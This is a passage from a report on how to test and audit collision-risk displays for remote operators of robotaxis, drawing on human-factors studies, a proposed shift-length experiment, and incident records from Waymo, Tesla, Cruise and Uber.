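Wang and colleagues used SART and NASA-TLX in their study of hazard monitoring. Eighteen postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University supervised a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone. In each trial, the vehicle or drone moved by itself for about ten seconds, then a sound warned of the danger. Up to three others converged on it at 15 m/s from about 50 metres away, a distance they could cover in just over three seconds.

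Participants had camera images on three large monitors, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each danger, or both. They took as long as they liked, then pressed a key and reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. They then filled in both questionnaires. Each person did three trials in each of the six conditions.

| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
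|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, ground vehicle | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Awareness, drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Workload, ground vehicle | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Workload, drone | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

For the ground vehicle with screens and vest, the paper's text gives a score of 23.69, but its table gives 25.45, which matches the total calculated from the component scores. Across both vehicles, awareness ratings were significantly higher when operators used the vest, with or without the screens, than when they used only the screens. Workload did not differ significantly between the interfaces.

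Wang and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness. They asked participants to name the dangers but did not publish how often the answers were right, so the result shows only how aware people felt. Participants felt more aware when they could see nothing than when they could see the whole scene.

SART scores rise when participants rate a situation as less demanding, and this accounted for more than half of the gain with the vest alone. Lower demand ratings are to be expected when three monitors showing traffic are switched off, although the difference in demand was not significant by itself. Participants rated their understanding significantly higher than with screens alone only when they had both the screens and the vest. Demand ratings also rose and fell with workload ratings, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90, so the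 two questionnaires partly measure the same thing.

The vest was also always right, whereas in a control room it would stay still for any pedestrian the software had missed.

### How felt risk rises and falls

A single rating at the end also does not show what happened during an event. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how risky people found 105 scripted motorway events, such as a car merging in front of an automated vehicle and braking hard. The 2,164 participants watched the events online in six-second clips and rated the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10, giving 141,628 ratings.

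The researchers then reconstructed a continuous curve of felt risk for each event. They assumed that felt risk rises after a known moment, such as the start of braking, and fades at a rate taken from a separate simulator study in which 25 people rated risk continuously. For nine simulator events they had set aside, the reconstructed curves differed from the continuous ratings by about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale.

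The single rating does not show how felt risk varies during a clip. Two clips both had a peak of just over 5, but felt risk averaged 5.41 in the one where the automated vehicle followed another closely throughout, and only 2.78 in the one where a vehicle ahead braked suddenly. In most events, felt risk rose around the manoeuvre and fell more gradually afterwards. If a researcher questions an operator a few seconds late, the operator may therefore still report a high risk when the danger has passed.

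People may also judge danger by different signs when it is rising than when it is falling. A model that He and colleagues trained to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements relied more on signs of conflict, such as relative speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash, while felt risk was rising, and more on spacing and speed while it was falling. This pattern describes how the model made its predictions, so it is only indirect evidence about what viewers attended to.

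The study did not compare felt risk with actual risk, as the researchers state, so it cannot show whether people were right to feel safer at the end of an event or whether a risk display would have corrected them. The viewers also played the role of someone using the automated vehicle, whereas a remote operator would join a scene halfway through. In a simulator, a researcher could ask operators to estimate the risk at several moments, then let the scene continue without intervention to see how often it ends in a collision.

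### Eye movements and body signals

Eye tracking records where people look without interrupting them. It works well in a control room because the operator sits in front of fixed screens. It can show that an operator never looked at a cyclist, or kept checking the risk figure and neglected the video. But people can look straight at something and fail to notice it, so eye tracking cannot show what the operator understood.

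Researchers can also measure heart rate, breathing, sweating and brain activity without questioning the operator, but the timing of such signals varies. Across the nine events in the simulator study that He and colleagues used, pupils typically widened 0.4 seconds before felt risk changed, while heart rate changed 2.5 seconds after it. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, so a system triggered by a rise in the operator's pulse would react late.

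Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to predict answers to SAGAT-style questions from six kinds of sensor. Their 31 participants did flight-simulator tasks for 24 minutes, with 12 pauses of 18 yes-or-no questions each. On data the models had not seen, the signals predicted 14% of the variation in perception scores, 26% in anticipation scores and 36% in total scores, but none in comprehension scores. Flight-simulator tasks differ from remote monitoring, but a remote assistant also needs comprehension to decide whether a van is parked or about to move.

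### Counting right and wrong interventions

The most direct test of a display is whether operators respond correctly and in time. Before the test, researchers decide which scenes need an intervention, what it should be, and the last moment it would still help. They then count the correct, late, needless and missed interventions.

Researchers have to report the share of dangerous requests refused, the share of harmless requests refused and overall accuracy together. Suppose 10 of 100 requests for approval are dangerous. An operator who refuses every request stops all 10 dangerous manoeuvres but also blocks 90 harmless ones. An operator who approves every request is right 90% of the time but allows all 10 dangerous manoeuvres. If researchers counted only the dangerous manoeuvres stopped, a display that merely made operators more cautious would seem very effective.

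An operator's actions also do not show the reasons behind them. An operator might refuse a turn because of a harmless parked car and never see the approaching cyclist. The refusal counts as correct, but the same operator might approve the turn the next day, when the parked car has gone and another cyclist is approaching. A few questions after selected scenes would show whether the operator had noticed the actual hazard.

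### Long quiet watches

Most remote staff answer requests. A company that instead asked them to watch for rising collision risk would be giving them a task that people do badly. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators, had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Later experiments with other dull watching tasks found the same decline.

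Driving can be just as monotonous. Linkov and Vanžura cite evidence that drivers' attention deteriorates on roads with little traffic, and warn that a remote driver's mind may wander too. In a study they cite, drivers who had been inactive for a long time became more aware when the car started communicating with them. A control room could similarly ask operators now and then to check a particular vehicle.

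Tests of remote operation have been too short and too eventful to measure the decline in operators' attention. In *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which compared virtual reality with ordinary screens, participants had to react to 18 relevant alerts and ignore 18 others within 15 minutes, an average of one alert every 25 seconds. The nine-car trials in Coventry also lasted only 15 minutes, while some of Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. A display could do well in all of these tests and still be inadequate for an operator who has seen nothing unusual for hours.

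### Why people check reliable software less

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Endsley's Human-Autonomy System Oversight model. According to the model, as software becomes more reliable, people trust it more and give less attention to what it is doing. They become less aware of its state, so they are less able to step in on the rare occasion when it fails.

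This happens even to conscientious people because checking a display that is rarely wrong almost never turns up a mistake. Suppose that a risk display misses a danger in one scene out of 100, and that checking the video takes 5.81 seconds, the average decision time in Mutzenich's monitor test. An operator who checks every scene spends about ten minutes on checks for each mistake found. If the display improves to one mistake in 1,000 scenes, that rises to about an hour and 37 minutes.

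Less checking does not always mean more accidents. If operators check half of the scenes at the first error rate, they overlook five mistakes per 1,000 scenes. If they check only one in twenty at the second rate, they overlook about one. The better display is still safer overall, but a company can no longer count the operator as a strong second safeguard, and the operator gets less practice at finding mistakes.

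Saghafian and colleagues cite a review of automated driving which reports that people need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. At 50 km/h, a vehicle would travel 375 metres in that time. The figure is for people inside the vehicle, not remote operators.

Saghafian and colleagues add that an overseer needs both the knowledge to understand the system and the power to change what it does. A risk display can supply only the knowledge. Training remote assistants to be vigilant will not help if they can see the danger growing but cannot stop the vehicle.

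### A test that could settle the question

A proposed study would test whether a risk display helps remote operators. Forty working operators would each do two eight-hour shifts in a simulated control room, one with the display and one without. Half of them would see each scene with the display and half without it, and nobody would see the same scene twice. Half would use the display in their first shift, so that practice does not favour either version.

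The operators tested should be professionals because experience changes how people respond. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on remote ship monitoring in which skilled operators were better at delaying unnecessary interventions. A display that helps students may show professionals only what they already know, or it may help professionals more because they can interpret it faster.

Operators handle ordinary requests for most of the shift, so tests should include this routine work. Remote drivers should go through the whole sequence that experts described to Wolf and colleagues, from waiting for a notification to returning the vehicle to automated driving. Remote assistants should go through the equivalent steps. The two jobs need separate tests because *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) warns that its findings on workload and awareness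 may not transfer to remote driving.

Each shift contains four real dangers at unpredictable times, two in the first half and two in the second. Comparing the halves would show whether the display becomes less useful as operators tire. Video arrives about 0.2 seconds late, commands take time to reach the vehicle, and the simulation keeps running while the operator thinks, so a slow response can end in a collision.

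In one of the four dangers, the display wrongly shows a low risk because the software has failed to detect a person. The display also shows a high risk in some harmless scenes, to test whether operators stop vehicles needlessly. The researchers should keep SAGAT pauses for separate, shorter sessions, because every pause would make a bored operator alert again.

The design produces 120 dangers with correct readings in each condition. If operators handle 60% of them in time without the display and 75% with it, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, assuming the dangers are independent. The test would probably detect that 15-point improvement, but it would miss a 5-point improvement.

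Wrong readings are harder to study because there are only 40 in each condition. If false reassurance cut the share of dangers handled in time from 60% to 40%, the margin of error on that 20-point drop would be 21 points. Detecting the drop reliably would take about 95 such dangers per condition, and so more than twice as many operators. The researchers could instead make the display wrong more often, but operators might then learn to distrust it.

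Together, the two results give a limit on how often the display can be wrong and still help overall. If the share of dangers that operators handle rises by *g* percentage points when the display is right and falls by *h* points when it is wrong, the display must be wrong for less than *g* ÷ (*g* + *h*) of dangers. With a gain of 15 points and a loss of 20, the limit is 43%. Needless stops would lower this limit.

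Earlier experiments meet some of these conditions:

| Study | With and without the aid | Participants | Rare dangers | Wrong readings | Delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues (boxes) | Yes | 37 people imagining the job | No, hazards in 9 of 15 videos | No | No | 30-second videos |
| Graf (predictive corridor) | Yes | 32 people in a simulator | No moving traffic | No | Yes, 0.4 s | 20 runs |
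| Kuczma and colleagues (three views) | Compared views | 18, of whom 5 had relevant experience | No, cones only | No | Real vehicle | About 45 minutes |
| Bogg and Birrell (fleet monitoring) | One border, at a few stops | 24 drivers with little monitoring experience | No, frequent stops | Partly, as some stuck cars sent no request | No | Four 15-minute trials |
| Wang and colleagues (vibrating vest) | Yes | 18 students and staff | No, a danger in every trial | No | No | Up to 2 hours, in short trials |

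None of the five studies tested a display of collision probability. LAVQA calculated one and included a delay, but its operators were simulated, so its results don't belong in this table. None of the five combined a long, quiet shift with a display that is occasionally wrong. A robotaxi company with a training simulator already has the staff and most of the equipment to test this.

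## Checking the display against incidents on the road

Until someone runs a test like that, the best evidence about real control rooms comes from incidents. There is no mention of a collision-risk display in the public records of the cases below, so they cannot be used to judge whether one works. It is still possible to ask whether a display would have shown the danger early enough to someone who could act on it.

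### A wrong answer about a school bus

The clearest recent mistake by a remote assistant happened in Austin, Texas. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

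Four human drivers passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped and before the agent answered. This may have led the agent to think that the bus was not loading, but the NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why they gave that answer. An NTSB spokesperson expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, according to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*.

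The agent could have prevented the violation, because the car was stationary and waiting for the answer. A collision probability is unlikely to have helped. The law makes drivers wait because a child might step out, but a calculation based on detected road users leaves out a child hidden by the bus. The display could have shown a figure close to zero, which would have seemed to support the wrong answer.

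An enlarged view of the stop arms would have helped the agent judge the signals more than a risk figure would. So would a few seconds of video, since a flashing light can be dark in any single frame. The question was also ambiguous, because "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking about each separately would at least show investigators which one the agent got wrong.

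Even a careful agent's "No" may not justify driving on. Suppose that passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly behind an inactive one. The car should then go only if the chance that the bus's signals are active is below about 0.1%. If that chance is 50% before the agent looks, and agents answer correctly 99% of the time, a "No" lowers it only to 1%. A second agent's "No" would lower it to 0.01%, but only if the two agents' mistakes were independent, which they would not be if both were looking at the same blurred picture.

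Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars near its buses, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo recalled the software involved in December 2025. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Neither the regulator's published count nor the district's separates cars that drove on by themselves from cars that followed an answer from remote staff, so an outsider cannot tell how much remote staff contributed to the problem.

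### Remote drivers who hit fixed objects

Tesla's remote operators can drive a car directly, and several have crashed while doing so. Tesla described these crashes in filings to NHTSA, which requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes that meet set criteria. The July 2025 account below comes from Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. The other two come from Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) and *Report 13781-15395* (2026), which reproduce Tesla's filings.

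| Date and place | What the remote operator did | Speed | Operator type in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Took over a stopped car, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | Not marked as remote |
| January 2026, Austin | Took over a stopped car and drove straight into a construction barricade | 9 mph | "None" |
| May 2026, Houston | Helped a car out of a dead end, drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph | "Remote (Commercial / Test)" |

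The first crash caused a minor injury, and the others caused only damage. In both Austin crashes, a safety monitor inside the car had asked for help. The reports do not describe the operators' screens or give the distance to the obstacle when the operator took over. NHTSA has made no finding of fault.

These operators could steer and brake, and the objects were not moving, so a display would have been more likely to help prevent a crash than in Austin's school-bus case. At 9 mph, an operator with a total delay of 2.25 seconds needs about 10 metres to stop. A line on the video at that distance, like the farther of the two in Ottopia's system, would have reached the barricade while the operator could still stop in time, if the car started far enough away. Sensors can also detect objects as large as a fence or a barricade in most conditions, though an automatic check on the vehicle would have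 been safer than a display.

If neither the software nor the operator could see the stump, a risk display would have shown clear ground. Low speed was the best protection. At 2 mph the same operator needs only about 2 metres to stop, and a collision does little damage if they don't stop in time.

All three cars were travelling below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey. The limit probably kept the crashes mild, but the operators still hit things that a driver in the seat might have avoided.

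### Impacts that left the control room no time

In the Cruise collision of October 2023, the car made a woman's injuries worse by moving again after it had stopped. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found three errors behind that movement. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and misjudged the car's position. Cruise explained that the system had classified the impact as coming from the side. The car therefore pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, instead of making an emergency stop.

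A collision-risk display using the same software would have been wrong when it mattered most. It could have shown a low risk of moving because the software could no longer account for the woman's position. The operator would also have had almost no time to respond. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in just over four seconds, which is less time than Mutzenich's participants needed to judge a stationary scene.

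According to Fortune (2024), an internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team in the control room saw, although it reconstructed nearly every other detail of the accident.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a report on how the company dealt with regulators afterwards, and Cruise (2024) filed it with California's Public Utilities Commission. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, but Cruise's representatives did not mention it in the meetings. The representatives intended to play the full video and let officials ask questions, but connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly.

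The lawyers could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown to the California DMV. They could tell which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether those employees had looked at the photographs that showed the car had moved. Someone investigating a risk display would have the same problem if the control room recorded only that an operator had connected to a vehicle.

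A remote assistant had even less chance to help in a Waymo collision in Santa Monica. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo car going 17 mph in the opposite lane braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records no action by a remote assistant until after the impact, when the assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

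At 17 mph, a car covers 17 metres during a 2.25-second delay, before the brakes act. The NTSB has not published how long the girl was in view, but she hurried out from between two cars, so she was probably visible for less than 2.25 seconds. A display could have marked the gaps in the queue as hidden from the sensors. That information would have been more useful to the driving software, which could have slowed the car, than to an assistant who had not been asked for help.

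### Five seconds of data and no useful warning

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its human monitor sat in the driver's seat, so the case is not evidence about remote operators. She had advantages they lack, including a direct view of the road, a brake pedal and no network delay.

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night as the vehicle approached at 45 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. But it never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software changed its label for her several times and recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

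Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the monitor to do it. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, describes the system starting a gradual slowdown and alerting the monitor about a second later, when only 0.2 seconds remained.

The monitor had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she told investigators that she had been watching the self-driving system's interface. In its final report, the NTSB instead concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and named this as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber for weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency.

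The alert came too late for the vehicle to stop. Assuming a steady 45 mph, the software detected the pedestrian from about 113 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 34 metres, so a monitor warned at that moment could have taken 3.9 seconds to respond and still stopped the vehicle in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the vehicle was 24 metres away, and even immediate braking at that rate could not have prevented the collision. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

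A collision probability calculated from the software's predictions would have stayed low until she was almost in front of the car, because those predictions were wrong. A simpler warning was possible much earlier, because something was in the road and the software kept changing its label. A display could treat repeated label changes as a reason for concern. Engineers would have to test how often harmless objects trigger the same warning, since a monitor who hears it all day may start to ignore it.

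### What a control room should record

Investigators could say little about the operators' screens in these cases. A company that installs a risk display should decide what to record before an incident happens. TRL, formerly Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, gives the fullest guidance on what to measure. *In-use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation* (Forrest, Head and colleagues, 2022) starts from things that can go wrong and works back through three levels of cause.

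A level 1 event is hazardous whatever its cause. Examples are a traffic violation, erratic driving, a vehicle stranded in a lane, or a close approach to another road user. Level 2 gives the general cause, such as the operator's inattention, poor vision, or trouble in the handover between person and software. Level 3 gives the specific fault. For the Austin bus, the violation is level 1 and the agent's mistaken view of the signals is level 2. The level 3 fault might be a blurred image, a badly worded question or a rushed agent, but nobody has published the evidence needed to tell which.

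Forrest and colleagues recommend recording the lower-level faults even when they lead to no event, because they may cause one later. Their measures include:

- the time from a vehicle's request to the operator's action
- the number, speed and frequency of interventions
- TTC and the distance to other objects
- network delay, including its range and standard deviation
- connection strength, bandwidth and the resolution of the video at the workstation.

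The list of measures was developed for a single car driving slowly on a closed test site, within its operator's sight. It sets no acceptable limits, and its developers note that nobody knows whether a remote operator needs the same safety margin as a driver in the vehicle. A fleet company can adopt the measures but will have to determine its own limits.

A risk display needs a more detailed log. The one below is a proposal based on the gaps in the cases above.

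| What to record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The screen as the operator saw it, with the age of each image | Whether the bus's stop arms were legible when the agent answered |
| Each risk value, its time window and the objects it covered | Whether a low figure came from a missing person |
| Each alert, and when the operator opened or silenced it | Whether the warning came too late or the operator ignored it |
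| Delay in both directions during that session | How much of the response time the network used up |
| Views opened, answers given and controls used | What the operator checked before deciding |
| The vehicle's response | Whether the software followed, changed or rejected the answer |

Saving the vehicle's data and redrawing the screen later would take less storage, but it would show what the operator should have seen, and the reconstruction might not reproduce a frozen picture or a missing box. Recording the actual screens takes a manageable amount of storage. At five megabits per second, one workstation produces about 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so 70 workstations running 24 hours a day would produce about 3.8 terabytes daily. A company could delete most of this after a few weeks and keep only the sessions needed for reviews.

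The clocks in the vehicle and the control room also have to agree. If they differ by half a second, an investigator may conclude that an operator pressed the brake before an alert when the operator actually pressed it after.

### Reviewing near misses and needless interventions

Crashes, violations, hard braking and complaints are obvious cases to review. The company also needs to review a random sample of ordinary answers, because a wrong "No" usually does no visible harm. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers who check 3,000 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If they check only 100, they will probably find none, and the company might wrongly conclude that its staff make no errors.

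Reviewers should first see only the recorded screen, up to the agent's decision, and give their own answer. Someone who already knows that the car passed a school bus will find the stop arms obvious. If most reviewers repeat the agent's mistake, the picture or the question needs to change. If nearly all of them answer correctly, the cause is more likely to be that agent's attention, training or workload.

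Investigators can then examine the full sensor data and interview the operator. Forrest and colleagues point out that logs cannot capture an operator's reasoning. An operator who didn't intervene at a red light may have trusted the software to stop or may have missed the light, and the log would look the same in both cases. The interview should take place soon after the incident, and the Uber monitor's account is a reason to check what the operator says against the recordings.

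Needless interventions require a different test. Most stops at a stated collision probability of 21% will seem in hindsight to have prevented nothing, but that does not make them mistakes. Reviewers should judge these stops as a group, using the simulated replays that engineers need to check calibration. If only one replay in a hundred ends in a collision, the displayed risk is too high and is causing unnecessary stops.

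The number of interventions is a poor measure by itself because it can fall either when the software improves or when operators stop noticing problems. A company should track it together with the rate of missed dangers in the random sample. The company should also track the slowest responses, not just the average waiting time, since the average can be two seconds even when one car has stood in a live lane for ten minutes.

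### What outsiders cannot see

The largest gap in the public record is how often remote staff help without an incident. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted five Tesla crashes with a remote driver in NHTSA's data by November 2026. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the crash rate is closer to 1% (five in 500 remote drives) or 0.01% (five in 50,000). Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is inevitable because the database includes only crashes.

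The data are also hard to search. In two of the five reports, Tesla did not list a remote operator in the driver-type field, and one appears only in the written account. Tesla had those accounts redacted as confidential until May 2026. Searching the driver-type field for remote operators would still miss both crashes. NHTSA also warns that multiple reports of the same crash can lead to double counting.

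Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, as one would expect from companies whose staff give advice and do not drive. The finding is not evidence of how good the advice is, because the reporting order covers only crashes, and the wrong answer in Austin did not cause one. That incident became public partly because the bus had its own cameras and the school district reported it. A similar mistake on a street without cameras might never be known.

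Regulators also withhold information. In its filing on the Waymo recall, NHTSA refers to "a large number" of school-bus incidents and says that a majority came after the software fix, but withholds the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. Without the total or the dates, a reader cannot tell whether the incidents were becoming less frequent.

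Neither the NTSB's preliminary reports on Waymo nor Tesla's crash reports describe what was on the operator's screen. Outside researchers therefore cannot check whether the display showed a danger, whether its probabilities were calibrated, or how many alerts the operator had already dismissed that day.

Forrest and colleagues argue that companies would learn more by pooling such data with each other, insurers and regulators. For remote assistance, the most useful figures would be the number of requests and interventions of each type, the share of sampled answers that proved wrong, and the spread of waiting times. None of these reveals how the driving software works. Companies may still fear embarrassment or commercial harm, as Tesla did when it argued for keeping its accounts of crashes secret. After Tesla released them, Electrek concluded that most of the 17 crashes had not been the automated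 system's fault.
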